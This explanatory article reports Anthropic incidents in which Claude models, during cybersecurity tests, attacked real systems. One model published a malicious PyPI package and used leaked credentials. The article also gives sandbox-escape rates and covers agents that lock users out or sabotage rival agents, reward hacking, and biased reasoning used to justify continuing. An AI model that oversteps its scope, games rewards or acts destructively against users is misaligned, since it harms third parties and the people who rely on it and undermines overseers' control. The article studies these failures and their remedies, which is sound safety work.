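An agent can also begin a permitted task and then go beyond it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player hacks a practice target to find hidden information. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

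In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional target company regularly installed a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model registered an account with a disposable email address and published a malicious package with the same name. Fifteen outside machines installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

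Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), covered three of the incidents. At the time, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Its later experiments made this explanation less convincing. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning reached that conclusion for about 1% of its actions. At one point it noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided that the internet was probably simulated.

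The model's statements about its surroundings also had little influence on its actions. The researchers replayed the moment before it committed to the upload and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet kept it from uploading by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

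Instructions to stay within bounds also lost much of their effect within a few turns. When Mythos 5 was reminded immediately before its next action that only the systems named in the task were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time. It stopped 55% of the time when one turn of its own activity came between the reminder and the next action, and 40% of the time when three turns did. Refusal tests that send a single request would miss this decline, because the model responds right after reading the request.

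Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, because the company had almost the same name as the fictional one. In replays, it questioned whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it engaged with the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

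In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did try to abort its task after accidentally making its target unreachable, but a configuration error had disabled the command. It tried to abort seven more times during the session, and also broke into a third party's machine. The researchers later gave a different, internal model involved in a similar incident a working way to end its task without penalty. That model always ended the task within four turns of finding that its target was down.

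Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no single cause in training. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 4% of recent models' training episodes, but they did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on, so the rewards did not obviously encourage them. A few computer-use tasks with no working solution may have contributed. In these, models sometimes guessed passwords or used a colleague's payment card on the grounds that the environment was simulated, which was true of those tasks.

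These are Anthropic's findings about its own models. It has also asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate independently.

### How often newer Claude models overstep

Anthropic then built two simulated tests to compare its models. In one, the only way to solve a capture-the-flag exercise was to go outside its stated scope. In the other, the model could finish a coding task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in the first test or tried to leave the sandbox in the second.

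| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. On the first test, though, they took harmful actions more often than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the improvement is clearer for sandboxes than for restraint in general.

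An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so none of these figures is an estimate for ordinary use. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had also said that some part of the situation was fake, which was true in these tests. A model that would have stopped in a real system could therefore still score badly. But Mythos 5 had also said this about real systems, so its developers can't simply dismiss its harmful actions in simulation.

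### Agents that lock people out

In November 2026, two posts on the forum LessWrong discussed the opposite problem, in which an agent objects to a task and then acts against the user. Their main example is a lockout at a startup. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) reports second-hand that the AI locked a user out of the company's AI system for more than 24 hours. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, simeon_c (2026) writes as that user's co-founder.

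hadad calls this a destructive refusal and gives two other examples. In one, an agent writes memory files to stop other agents from completing a task. In the other, a product responds to a malicious instruction hidden in a document by switching to a weaker model, which is easier to attack. That switch comes from a separate safeguard and not from the model's own restraint. Neither post names the model behind the lockout or quotes a response from its developer, so the public account comes from the user's side.

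simeon_c's hypothesis is that training against misuse caused the lockout. In this view, making a model resist every attempt to get help with cyberattacks leaves it "paranoid" about anything related to them, and it begins to treat legitimate users as threats. As evidence, simeon_c points out that many recent incidents have involved cybersecurity. But agents in cybersecurity work often have the permissions needed to cause this kind of harm, and developers test them heavily, so incidents might cluster there anyway.

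Refusal training also leads models to refuse some legitimate security work, as Campbell and colleagues found with student defenders. That could explain why an agent objected to a harmless task, but not why it locked someone out instead of just declining.

Conflict between agents can produce similar behaviour without a request for misuse. According to The Shift's *Claude started a war and lost*, Anthropic gave three Claude agents the same codebase and secretly told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. The agents treated one another's changes as hostile, and some repeatedly stopped their rivals' work or locked them out of resources. The experiment shows that competing goals can be enough to trigger a lockout, but it doesn't rule out simeon_c's explanation, because these models had also been through misuse training.

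The number of agents may also matter. simeon_c's earlier post about the lockout describes a swarm of agents, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that agents that behave safely on their own often don't in groups. Another possibility is that an agent comes to treat preventing harm as its task and pursues it as recklessly as Mythos 5 pursued its flag.

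simeon_c proposes an experiment that could help decide between these explanations. Researchers would give agents a series of tasks ranging from ones close to cyberattacks to ones with no connection to them, and measure how often the agents act against the user. If misuse training is responsible, such actions should become much more common near cybersecurity. To separate the training from the subject itself, researchers would also need to compare models with different amounts of misuse training, as simeon_c suggests in another proposal. simeon_c already favours removing most cybersecurity safeguards, but one incident with an unknown cause is little support for such a large change.

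hadad wants to keep refusals but have agents stop and tell the user, leaving bans and reports to the company that provides the model. If an agent can lock out anyone who looks dangerous, an attacker could plant a file that makes an innocent user look dangerous. The effects could be severe in a hospital, where an agent might mistake routine maintenance of the records system for an attack and cut doctors off in the middle of a procedure. Real attackers, meanwhile, could run the agent on an isolated machine where it had nothing important to lock. hadad allows for exceptions in very extreme cases, but an agent would still have to recognize those cases correctly.

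### Stopping, asking and declining without side effects

A chat model can refuse by writing a sentence, but an agent may have to stop after hundreds of actions, and its restraint has to hold at each one. If an agent had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of overstepping at every action, it would overstep at least once in about 85% of runs of 1,881 actions, the length of Mythos 5's run.

Rewarding an agent only for finished tasks does not teach it to stop. If a task is impossible, the agent gets nothing for giving up but might get the full reward for a forbidden shortcut that fools the program checking the result. Anthropic suspects that this behavior, called reward hacking, is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox. In a simulation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, none of the eight models in the table carried out the attack, but a version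 of Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack did in 38% of runs.

Anthropic has tested a more direct remedy, in which developers take an ordinary training task, add a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

This could also make a model give up too easily. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle and the task has a probability $q$ of being impossible. If the task is possible, the agent will finish it with probability $s$ by continuing. If training gives 1 for stopping on an impossible task or finishing a possible one, and 0 otherwise, then stopping earns more on average when

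$$q > (1-q)\,s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

With $s = 0.8$, the agent should stop when $q$ is above 44%. If nearly every obstacle in training makes the task impossible, the agent does best by quitting whenever it meets one. Training therefore also needs to include obstacles the agent can legitimately overcome.

Anthropic had this worry about Mythos 5, so it trained one version with a few early environments of this kind and another without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released it, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now considers removing the environments a mistake and no longer thinks they were a major cause of laziness.

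In a later experiment, researchers resumed Mythos 5's training from an intermediate checkpoint, using a broader set of these environments. A model graded biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 2.8 after the new training and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The result supports the method, but the released version's rewards also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions, so the environments may not explain the whole difference. The score measures how the trained model reasons, not how often it causes harm.

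That penalty could make it harder to teach agents to ask first. Users don't want an agent that checks every detail, but Opus 4.7 needed to check whether it had permission. When researchers asked who had authorized its attack and whether the authorization covered a real company's systems, it admitted every time that it didn't have permission, so it could recognize the problem but had not raised it. A reward that penalizes needless questions would therefore also have to penalize acting without asking a necessary one.

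Training an agent to decline without side effects requires checking what it did as well as what it wrote. A grade based only on the final message would be the same for "I can't help with this" whether the agent had stopped or had also changed the user's password. Stopping immediately can also cause damage. An agent that discovers a problem after moving half of a customer database may need to restore the records before it stops, then tell the user what it changed. A suitable test would interrupt agents at different points in a task and compare the state of the system before and after they decline.
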